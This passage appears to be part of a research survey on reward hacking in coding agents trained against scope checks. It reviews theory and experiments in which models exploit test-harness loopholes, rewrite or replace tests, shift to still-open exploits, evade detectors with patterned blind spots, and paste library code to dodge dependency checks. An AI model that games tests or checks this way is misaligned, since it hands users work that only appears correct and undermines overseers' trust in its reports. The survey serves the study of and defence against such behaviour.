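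*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argues that adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and it warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models. Model weakness offers no such reassurance for scope checks, because pasting in a library takes no elaborate strategy.

The four mechanisms often occur together, and pasted code could fit more than one of them. The mechanisms help a developer think about where a check might fail, but they don't predict how often an agent will exploit the failure.

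### Why almost every proxy can be gamed

A stricter approach is to ask when a proxy is safe to optimize at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this in terms of *policies*, where a policy is a complete way of behaving, including the probability of each choice. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

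J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy but worsens the true result. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must clean each room completely or not at all. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a reward can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. The dependency check fails this test if a user minds 900 pasted lines more than one new line in the manifest.

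The problem is worse when the agent can change how often it produces each outcome. Suppose a user values an in-scope fix at 1, a working fix with an unrequested package at 0.5, and a failed patch at 0. With a penalty of 0.3 per package, the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. These rank the outcomes correctly, and the agent has no substitute such as pasting in the example. But an agent that always adds the package and always passes gets an average reward of 0.7 for work the user values at 0.5. An agent that always attempts the in-scope fix and passes 60% of the time gets only 0.6, although the user values its work at 0.6 on average.

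| Policy | Average value to the user | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the package, always passes | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Attempts the in-scope fix, passes 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reward is higher for the agent that the user likes less. Only a penalty of exactly 0.5 prevents this at every pass rate.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally. This holds even when only policies that score nearly the maximum are considered. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so the first result applies. The proof assumes a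 finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A coding session meets these conditions if the state includes the whole transcript up to a fixed length.

This result is about what could happen. A proxy counts as hackable if the two rewards disagree on even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny and training is very unlikely to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

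*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the agent before training on scope checks, the checks are hackable only if the fully optimized agent serves users worse than the original agent did. That comparison is more useful to a developer, and its result can differ by project.

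### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which harm is certain. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can contain at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot optimizes a reward that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L).

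If the optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed room to raise a mentioned attribute, and get a higher reward. This happens even though lowering an unmentioned attribute earns no reward in itself.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement and the minimum for the others is zero, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises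 at first and then falls as optimization continues.

By their main theorem, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually does unlimited harm if two conditions hold. The state of the world must become either impossible or undesirable when pushed far enough in any direction, and at least one attribute the reward leaves out must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help produce the first condition. For example, the more revenue a system already has, the less another unit is worth and the more of the other attributes it requires giving up.

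For a patch, the mentioned attributes are passing tests and the three counts, and the unmentioned ones include readability, ease of updating and correct licence notices. The theorem doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes that more of a mentioned attribute always raises the reward, while the reward for a patch has a ceiling. Once the tests pass and every count is zero, the agent gains nothing by making the code less readable. It gains from making an unmentioned attribute worse only on tasks where it still sometimes fails and doing so would help it pass more often. The import job is such a task, but an easy task that the agent already solves cleanly is not.

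Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, because any gain in the reward is then a real gain. Developers want something similar from a scope check, which should keep everything as it was except what the user asked for. But the three checks protect only a few attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and partly unknown set is difficult.

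Another remedy is to update the reward during optimization. If the reward always includes the attributes the person currently cares about most, and the robot moves in small steps and wastes nothing, each step improves the person's situation. A developer who inspects patches during training and revises the checks does something similar, although nobody has proved that real training meets those conditions.

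### Paying for what can be measured

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a standardized test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The employer chooses a pay rate for test results. If the teacher's results contain no random noise, the best pay rate is

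pay rate = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The employer should therefore pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 and each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best rate is 0.5.

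The best bonus rate can be zero. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time, but may be unable to measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, and time spent on one task comes out of the other, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect them. A fixed wage then works better, if the contractor is willing to do some good work without a bonus.

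Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the incentive for competing tasks. In the same way, the dependency check's penalty on declaring a package encourages the agent to paste the package's code instead.

The formula also allows the opposite result. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay more than the measured work is worth. An agent that learns to keep its patches to a few files may well find it easier to leave other code alone. Whether checked and unchecked forms of restraint compete or support each other has to be measured, and the theory's prediction depends on the answer.

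The economic model also treats the worker's preferences as fixed. A teacher can return to the old way of teaching when a bonus ends. Training, however, changes the model's weights, so the new habits remain after the developer stops computing the reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws a clear analogy between a reward that omits something and a contract that cannot cover every situation. The analogy is a good source of hypotheses, but the economic theorems don't prove anything about trained networks.

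Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to close this gap by adapting the economic model to AI agents. Their agent spreads a limited effort budget over N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. They explicitly include rule-based checks among the possible evaluations. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than goals the agent has already absorbed, drives its behaviour. The agent gives a covered dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward for that dimension and w is its value to the developer. An uncovered dimension gets only (1 − λ)w.

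Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an uncovered dimension, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal. For example, suppose the developer values two dimensions equally (w = 1 for both), quality grows with the square root of effort, the evaluation covers one dimension with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the covered dimension instead of 50%, and the total value falls by about 5%, which is a fairly small loss.

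A further result is that checks can cover a smaller share of quality as an agent gains tools. If each tool adds a dimension of quality and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. A developer who maintains one check per tool would cover 18% of the dimensions with 10 tools and less than 10% with 20. The exact shares depend on how one divides quality into dimensions, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, but an agent with a shell, a package manager and a network connection can combine them in many ways that no check examines.

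The proofs hold only if an agent behaves as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among separate qualities. Wang and Huang defend this assumption as a useful description that experiments could test, but leave the experiments to future work. They accept that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They also conjecture, with an incomplete proof, that sufficiently capable agents will put resources into making the evaluation less effective. The proved results concern neglect of unmeasured qualities. An agent that pastes in a library does something extra, so applying the results to it is an analogy.

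### When displacement should not happen

The theories also suggest that a scope check should work most clearly when the substitute earns less reward than complying, for instance because the agent runs out of turns while writing a replacement for the library. A second check that sometimes catches the substitute can have the same effect. In the import job, pasting passes 28 percentage points more often than the in-scope fix, so a penalty of 0.6 would have to apply to the pasted version about 47% of the time to cancel its advantage.

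Displacement also requires the agent to try the substitute at least once. In a run of 12,000 rollouts, a behavior that occurs once in a thousand rollouts would appear about 12 times, but one that occurs once in a million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. A few attempts may be enough, however. When only one rollout in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6, compared with +1.7 each when two pass. Rare tricks are therefore reinforced most strongly on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed.

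Stopping the optimization early can also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting optimization when objectives are misspecified. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall. The rule prevented the fall in every simulated environment tested, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss seemed smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

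In the import job with a penalty of 0.3, the best time to stop training is when the share of in-scope fixes peaks. If each behaviour grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, that share peaks at about 70%. By then, total overreach has dropped from 40% to 30%, but pasting has risen from 5% to about 15%. The three counts are still improving, so the developer cannot tell from them that it is time to stop.

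In the last case, the rule covers the whole class of unwanted changes, as a ban on the centre square does in tic-tac-toe. This is possible for some classes of software changes. A byte-by-byte comparison can establish that `dates.py` has not changed, and no rewording or renaming gets around it. But it cannot establish that the functions in `dates.py` still behave the same when the program runs, because other code can replace them at runtime (monkey-patching). A developer can therefore get a complete rule by choosing a narrow enough target, such as the file's contents, but users care about how the program behaves. Arbital recommends restricting the system to a list of permitted strategies instead of banning unwanted ones. The file check does this for paths, but not for what the agent writes in those files.

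### Turning the penalty into a constraint

A developer can also require F, D and C to be zero, rather than subtract a penalty for them, and train the agent to pass the tests within that limit. Skalse and colleagues name this approach, constrained reinforcement learning, as a possible alternative to optimizing a reward. It solves one problem with penalties. As with a gate, a high pass rate cannot make up for a violation, and the developer doesn't have to choose the weights.

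The constraint doesn't help with a violation that the rule fails to count. In the import job, the pasted library is still the best permitted option, as it was under the gate. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model already has the form of a constraint, since their regulator permits only states above a threshold, and they note that multiple measures and restrictions behave similarly.

A constraint can also create new mismatches between the reward and the user's preferences. In the earlier example, the user values a working fix with an unrequested package at 0.5, but a gate gives it a reward of 0. Under the gate, an agent that attempts only in-scope fixes and passes 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average, while an agent that always adds the package and always passes earns 0. The user would prefer the second agent, but training with this gate favors the first.

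Constraints work when the developer can recognize the activity they forbid. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside work most severely when they cannot easily measure the work done for the firm. This seems to support strict scope rules, but their model assumes that the employer can tell outside work from inside work. A developer who only counts manifest entries cannot make that distinction when the agent adds a library as source code.

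## Experiments that block one exploit and watch for the next

An experiment can measure how often a model switches to an uncounted route by closing one route during training and recording what the model does next. No published experiment appears to have done this with scope checks, but several have done something similar with *loopholes*, which are flaws that let a model earn the reward without doing the task. Most of these loopholes were in the tests that grade programming exercises.

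### Three loopholes, two of them closed

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. The test harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the results, was incomplete. It had known loopholes in how it compared answers, in how it treated programs that stop early, and in a configuration file that the test tool loads automatically. A complete harness measured whether the solutions really worked, but its scores did not enter the reward. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed harness and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

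During training, the pass rate rose to 86% on the flawed harness, but on the complete one it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Hacks reached 25% of attempts at about step 164 and later levelled off near 65%. At about step 180, when 40% of attempts were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the model.

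They also measured whether the model could recognize an exploit, separately from whether it used one. They showed it a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited harness would accept it, and what would make that possible. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The recognition score is the share of solutions for which all three answers got at least 4.

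| Reward after step 180 | Result |
|---|---|
| Flawed harness, unchanged | Recognition score 0.78 |
| Only the answer-comparison loophole open | Hacks of this type in 61% of attempts after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration-file loophole open | Hacks of this type in 54% of attempts after 60 steps |
| Only the early-stop loophole open | Hacks of this type in 49% of attempts after 60 steps |
| All three loopholes closed | Recognition score 0.73 |
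| Complete harness | Hacks down to 6% after 20 steps and later 3%, recognition score 0.71 |
| Random numbers | Hack-like solutions in 4% to 7% of attempts, recognition score down towards 0.15 |

Closing two of the three loopholes did not bring hacking below the 40% at which the copies started. In each of these branches, 85% to 91% of the hacks used the loophole that was still open, as the nearest unblocked strategy problem predicts. The rest must have passed the harness some other way, since a solution that fails it doesn't count as a hack. The model's ability to explain the open loophole rose 12, 15 and 17 steps before its use of the loophole did in the three branches. Asking the model about a loophole could therefore give a developer a short warning, although the question also hints that the loophole exists.

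The conditions made it easy for the model to switch exploits. All three loopholes earned the same reward, and none required solving the problem. The model had been hacking for some time with all three open, so it may already have used the one that remained. The experiment therefore shows a fast switch between available exploits, which is easier than inventing a new one. The branch with all three closed is a better test of whether the model can invent one, but the text reports its recognition score and not its hack rate.

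Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model forgot the exploits. They trained one copy on the complete harness for 80 steps, which reduced hacking to 3% of attempts, and then restored the flawed harness. Hacking rose to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that rate from the start of training. The better reward had stopped the model from using the exploits, but the recognition score had hardly changed. If the same holds for scope checks, an agent that learned to paste in libraries under a careless rule could stop when the developer adds a detector for copied code, then quickly resume in a later training run without the detector.

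Larger models also hacked more often. With the flawed harness throughout, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family ended with hacks in 8% of attempts, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A developer who tests a reward on a small model to save money could wrongly conclude that it is safe. All these results come from one kind of programming task with known loopholes, and every branch started from the same saved model.

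An exploit can also change form when the reward stays the same. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports on a model that could earn its reward by rewriting the tests. The early rewrites mostly failed because the model's own solutions couldn't pass the new tests, and the model turned to solving the problems. After about 25 steps, it went back to rewriting tests in a different way that worked. A developer who had stopped measuring at step 20 would have seen the hack rate fall and missed its return.

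### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested what happens when someone closes every exploit as it appears. They built 72 simulated environments from rules like those institutions use, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan, such as one for a traveller who wants the cheapest fare. A second language model works out the plan's consequences and computes a score.

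After each round of training, the system turns every successful exploit into a new written rule and adds it to the model's instructions. A plan that breaks any rule on the list gets no reward, and the list covers more exploits with every round. Most runs lasted 10 rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100.

| Environment | Different exploits found | Rules added | Plans that passed in the last round |
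|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% |

Exploits kept appearing through all 100 rounds, but the best scores mostly came early, so the patches did make exploitation less rewarding. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans followed the wording of the new rules and kept the mechanism of the old exploit. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the rules banned an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism. For example, "No new entries in the manifest" bans the line that a new package adds to a file, while the developer is concerned about the outside code. The zero pass rates in the last column could mean that the rules had stopped the exploits, or that the list of rules had grown until no plan, honest or not, could satisfy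 it.

The drug-patent run shows how closing one route can lead to the next. In the United States, a company that sues the maker of a generic drug can delay the generic's approval by 30 months, and companies used to obtain several such delays. The first rule in the run allowed only one delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next rules limited payments to generic makers that agree to wait, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules dealt with tactics that bills in Congress address but no law yet bans. The model may well have read about this history before the experiment, so the order of the rules is weak evidence that it discovered anything.

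With the same growing list of rules, the model found 43% of the documented loopholes in the real regulations when its weights were unchanged and 61% when they were trained. This fits the earlier distinction between a rule that blocks an action and a rule that enters the reward. In the environments set in invented worlds, the rates were nearly equal, at 51% and 52%, perhaps because each of those environments has a single planted loophole.

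Liu and colleagues also multiplied the simulation's penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many documented loopholes the model found. Likewise, on paper, doubling the penalty in the import job had no effect on a pasted library that never triggered it. The most effective change to the training method, among those they tried on three environments, was making the model's choices less random, so that it tried fewer unusual plans. This cut the share of documented loopholes it found from 70% to 57%.

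These were short written plans in a simulation, and Liu and colleagues present them as evidence for a mechanism without claiming to measure real damage. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of the plans. The experiment does not show what happens when the person writing the patches understands the mechanism. Patching did end for a set of repository-repair tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model. An agent searched the model's training environments for exploits, and the developers closed what it found until it could find no more.

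### A penalty that covered every hack

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) obtained good results with a simple penalty. In its task, a model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with the numbers, the target and its answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. The reward is 1 if the test passes, so a model can earn it by finding a correct expression, by changing the numbers or the target to suit a wrong one, or by replacing the test. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers knew exactly which solutions were hacks.

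Khalifa and colleagues tried eight models, and only two learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. When reinforcement learning followed this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, reached a hack rate above 96%. They used this model to compare four remedies.

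| Remedy | Hacking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for each hack | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recover and keep improving |
| Instruction not to change the test | Below 20%, and faster than with penalties | Fall to zero with a strict wording, settle near 40% with a milder one |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the instruction is gone | Fall early in training, then partly recover |
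| Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest of all |

*Inoculation prompting* means telling the model during training that it may use the exploit, then leaving that instruction out afterwards, so that the model connects the exploit with the instruction. The model hacked almost every time during training and almost stopped without the instruction. A developer could try this with scope by saying in the training prompt that new packages are welcome and omitting this in normal use. Nobody appears to have tested it, and an agent might connect adding packages with coding tasks in general, since many real requests also don't mention packages.

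Filtering the examples requires a reliable check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed collection, whereas the penalty requires a detector that runs on every rollout. The detector is easy to build here because a hack always changes something other than the answer, and Khalifa and colleagues point out that comparing the files before and after will reveal the change. Their penalty is therefore similar to a scope check with a rule that covers every possible violation.

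Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always hacked by replacing the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without the fine-tuning, never touched the test file and always changed the target number in the file meant for its answer. A cruder rule that allowed edits to the answer file but not the test file would have caught nearly all the 7B model's hacks and none of the 3B model's. Khalifa and colleagues did not train with such a partial rule. Doing so might have produced displacement even in this small setting.

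The penalty also left some incentive to hack on problems the model couldn't solve. A hack with the largest penalty still earned 0.25, while an honest attempt that failed earned nothing. The penalty probably worked because the model could learn to solve most of the problems, and an honest solution earned the full reward.

The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the typical cheat is to write the expected answers of the visible tests into the solution. The penalty did not cover this, yet training with larger penalties reduced it from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On LeetCode problems it fell from 14% to 3%. Penalizing one form of cheating therefore seems to have reduced another instead of shifting the model toward it. However, the original model cheated in only 3% of such solutions on HumanEval,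 so the penalty limited the harm from training but did not undo it. The solutions were single answers to small problems, and the comparison of remedies covers only one model.

### Predictable and random mistakes

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties and inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in one coding and one medical environment. With the best interventions, the model performed about as well as one trained without a loophole, and hacking did not rise significantly. The paper lists imperfect detectors and large differences between training runs as caveats, and most detectors do make mistakes in practice.

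Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on LeetCode problems. A solution earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and the model can get both by replacing the function that runs the tests. The researchers penalized hacks that a detector caught. One detector was a second language model that judged the answer, and another was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They repeated every run ten times with the same model, changing the order of the training data. With either detector, most runs still ended in hacking.

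They then built an artificial detector that has access to the correct verdicts but gives the wrong one at random in a fixed share of cases. With 90% or even 70% accuracy, it matched or beat the judge and the probe at preventing hacking, although both had been at least as accurate before training. Because its mistakes are random, the model can't learn to produce the kind of answer the detector gets wrong. The judge's and the probe's mistakes followed patterns, and hacks that fit those patterns became more common during training.

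If the detector catches 90% of hacks and misses the rest at random, a caught hack keeps only the 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5, so hacking earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns more, about 1.25, because the model solves roughly 35% of the problems. But if the detector is equally accurate overall and always misses one particular kind of hack, that kind earns 3.5 every time, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt, and training will favour it.

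A scope check makes mistakes of this second sort. The dependency check counts declared packages but misses pasted ones every time it runs. It may be very accurate on ordinary patches, since they rarely contain pasted libraries, but that says little about how reliable the check will be in training.

Wong and colleagues also found that detectors with more influence on the reward suppressed hacking better, but that models learned to evade them more often. This suggests that large weights on the three counts could reduce hacking but also lead to more evasion. In their experiments, adding easier problems to the training reduced hacking with or without a detector. An agent that can already do a task within scope has less to gain from hacking.

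### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the check covered | What it left open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues, two loopholes closed | Two known loopholes | A third with the same reward | Hacking continued through the third |
| Liu and colleagues | The wording of each exploit found | Variants with the same mechanism | New exploits for 100 rounds, mostly with lower scores |
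| Khalifa and colleagues, penalty | Every hack | Nothing | Hacking below 20%, correct answers improved |
| Wong and colleagues, artificial detector | Each hack with the same probability | Nothing the model could learn | Less hacking than with realistic detectors, or as little |
| Wong and colleagues, judge and probe | Most hacks | Hacks that fitted a pattern | Most runs ended in hacking |

The penalties that worked covered every kind of hack, and penalized each kind either every time or with the same probability. When the check missed a kind of hack that the model could reach and that earned more than honest work, the model usually learned to use it. The size of the penalty mattered much less. Khalifa and colleagues got hacking below 20% with a penalty of 0.25, while Liu and colleagues saw little change with penalties twenty times the original.

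Whether a model can reach a substitute exploit depends partly on its earlier training. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. With 5% cheating, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19%, and with 10% or 20% it reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but more slowly with fewer cheating examples. Examples of pasted libraries are already common because open-source projects often contain copied files, so a coding model's training data probably includes far more vendored code than attempts to cheat a test harness.

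These experiments use different models, tasks and rewards, so they cannot isolate one cause. The successful penalty of Khalifa and colleagues also had the advantage of problems the model could learn to solve. The artificial detector comes closest to a clean comparison, since the task and the model stayed the same and only the pattern of mistakes changed.

### From test loopholes to scope checks

The way training responds to an incomplete rule should carry over. The three checks miss the same things every time, so they are more like the judge and the probe than like the artificial detector.

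The reward for getting around a scope rule is probably smaller. A model that replaces the test gets full marks for a problem it had only a 35% chance of solving. An agent that pastes in a library gains only the difference between two pass rates, which is zero on many tasks. Displaced overreach should therefore be rarer and slower to appear than the hacks in these experiments.

The substitutes also differ in how much work they take. Hard-coding a setting or adding a comment that turns off a warning takes one line, and moving a change into an allowed file takes little more. Writing a replacement for a large library can use up much of a session. If displacement appears in a real training run, it will probably show up in hard-coded settings and allowed files before replacement libraries, but this is an inference, and no experiment has compared them.

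Displaced overreach would also be harder to measure than test loopholes. In every experiment on test loopholes, a complete harness or a line of arithmetic can determine exactly whether the model cheated, and Beigi and colleagues could stop hacking by switching to such a harness. No equivalent exists for scope, so human reviewers or a language model would have to judge the patches. If the judge's verdict entered the reward, the agent could learn the judge's patterns as well. The published experiments also use single answers or short plans, while a coding agent may take dozens of actions, with many more places to put an unrequested change.

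Some test loopholes require the model to go beyond the scope of its task. In the harness of Beigi and colleagues, the configuration-file loophole uses a file that no programming exercise asks for, so a file check would flag it. The check would miss the answer-comparison and early-stop loopholes, which need nothing outside the solution itself. It would have closed only one of the three loopholes, and the model in that experiment kept hacking even after two were closed.

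## Experiments that reward small edits and the right files

A reward can also penalize a model for how much it changes. This leaves fewer loopholes than a list of banned exploits, because almost any unwanted change increases the penalty. Several groups trained models this way in 2026, and most reported smaller edits with little or no loss of correctness. Their results are the best evidence that not every mechanical rule fails under training, although the tasks are much narrower than a coding agent's work.

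### How to count an excess edit

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built a test in which they knew the smallest correct fix in advance. They took 400 short Python functions from the benchmark BigCodeBench and put one or two small bugs into each, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The smallest repair is to undo the bugs, which for half of the functions changes a single token (one word or symbol of the programming language).

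Their measure builds on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. They count it in tokens, ignore comments and formatting, and divide by the length of the longer function body. If C is the buggy function, G the known fix and M the model's repair, then

excess edit = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If a 100-token function needs one token changed and the model changes 21 without altering the function's length, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. This is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 settings of recent models. In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

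Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of functions that passed their tests from 81.5% to 83.7%. Setting a three-line budget in the request had an even larger effect on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, lowering its excess from 0.123 to 0.024 while its pass rate hardly changed. Training is worthwhile only if it improves on what a sentence in the prompt can achieve.

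Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. When a majority found one patch easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess in 95% of cases. A separate audit of 100 repairs with a large excess found unnecessary edits in 79, while 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. So the measure reflects what reviewers care about quite well, at least before anyone trains a model on it.

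### Training on the measure

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs with injected bugs. The reward for a repair with excess e was

r = 0.1 − e if the tests pass, and r = −0.2 if they fail

An exact fix earns 0.1. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one, which is a harsh choice that many users would not make. The model still repaired more of the test programs with the full reward (78.2%, with an average excess of 0.050) than with a reward for passing tests alone (73.5%, with an average excess of 0.189).

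They compared this with three ways of training on stored examples and tested all four models on 20 kinds of bug that had not appeared in training. *Cognitive complexity* is a measure of how hard code is to follow, and it rises with branches and nesting. LiveCodeBench is a general test of programming.

| Training method | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added complexity | Change on LiveCodeBench |
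|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer the smallest working repair over the largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated the known fixes repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bug and fewer than half of the others. Zhu and colleagues link this to earlier findings that imitation overfits to narrow synthetic data. Its training examples only reversed a fixed list of corruptions, so the model probably learned that list. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own repairs and earns a high reward for any small one that works. Training a small add-on to the network, with the original weights frozen, gave nearly the same result, which suggests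 that the model could already make small repairs and mainly had to learn to prefer them.

Complexity was held out of the reward as a check, and it improved along with the excess. When Zhu and colleagues added complexity to the reward, both were worse than without it. The excess was 0.151, and added complexity was 0.769, above the 0.677 reached with a reward for correctness alone. They suspect the complexity score is too coarse for one-token bugs.

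The habit also carried over to real bugs in Java, a language not used in the training. On bugs confined to one method, the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The model repaired so few bugs that this is only modest support.

### Ranking correct repairs by size

The reward in *QiMeng-PRepair* doesn't need a known fix. It measures cost as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. When a group of rollouts is accurate enough for the size penalty to apply, a correct repair earns

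R = 1 − β · s((cost − average cost) / standard deviation)

Here s is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are calculated over only the group's correct repairs. A wrong repair gets a reward of 0.

The best setting for Python had β = 0.05, so a correct repair always received a reward of at least 0.95. This small penalty can matter because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight repairs in a group are correct, four with a cost of 0.1 and four with a cost of 0.5, their rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four repairs had passed and four had failed. A small scope penalty could likewise steer training on tasks that the agent already solves reliably.

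The paper's strictest measure is the share of attempts that are correct and change no more lines than the reference fix. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Verilog is a language for describing computer hardware.

| Training | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
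| Reward with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the over-editing much worse, so a developer who leaves edit size out of the reward may be training the model to rewrite more. This effect is stronger than expected for the neighbouring module in the first section, where the reward neither encouraged nor punished an unnecessary rewrite. Here the rewrite seems to have helped the model reach a correct answer.

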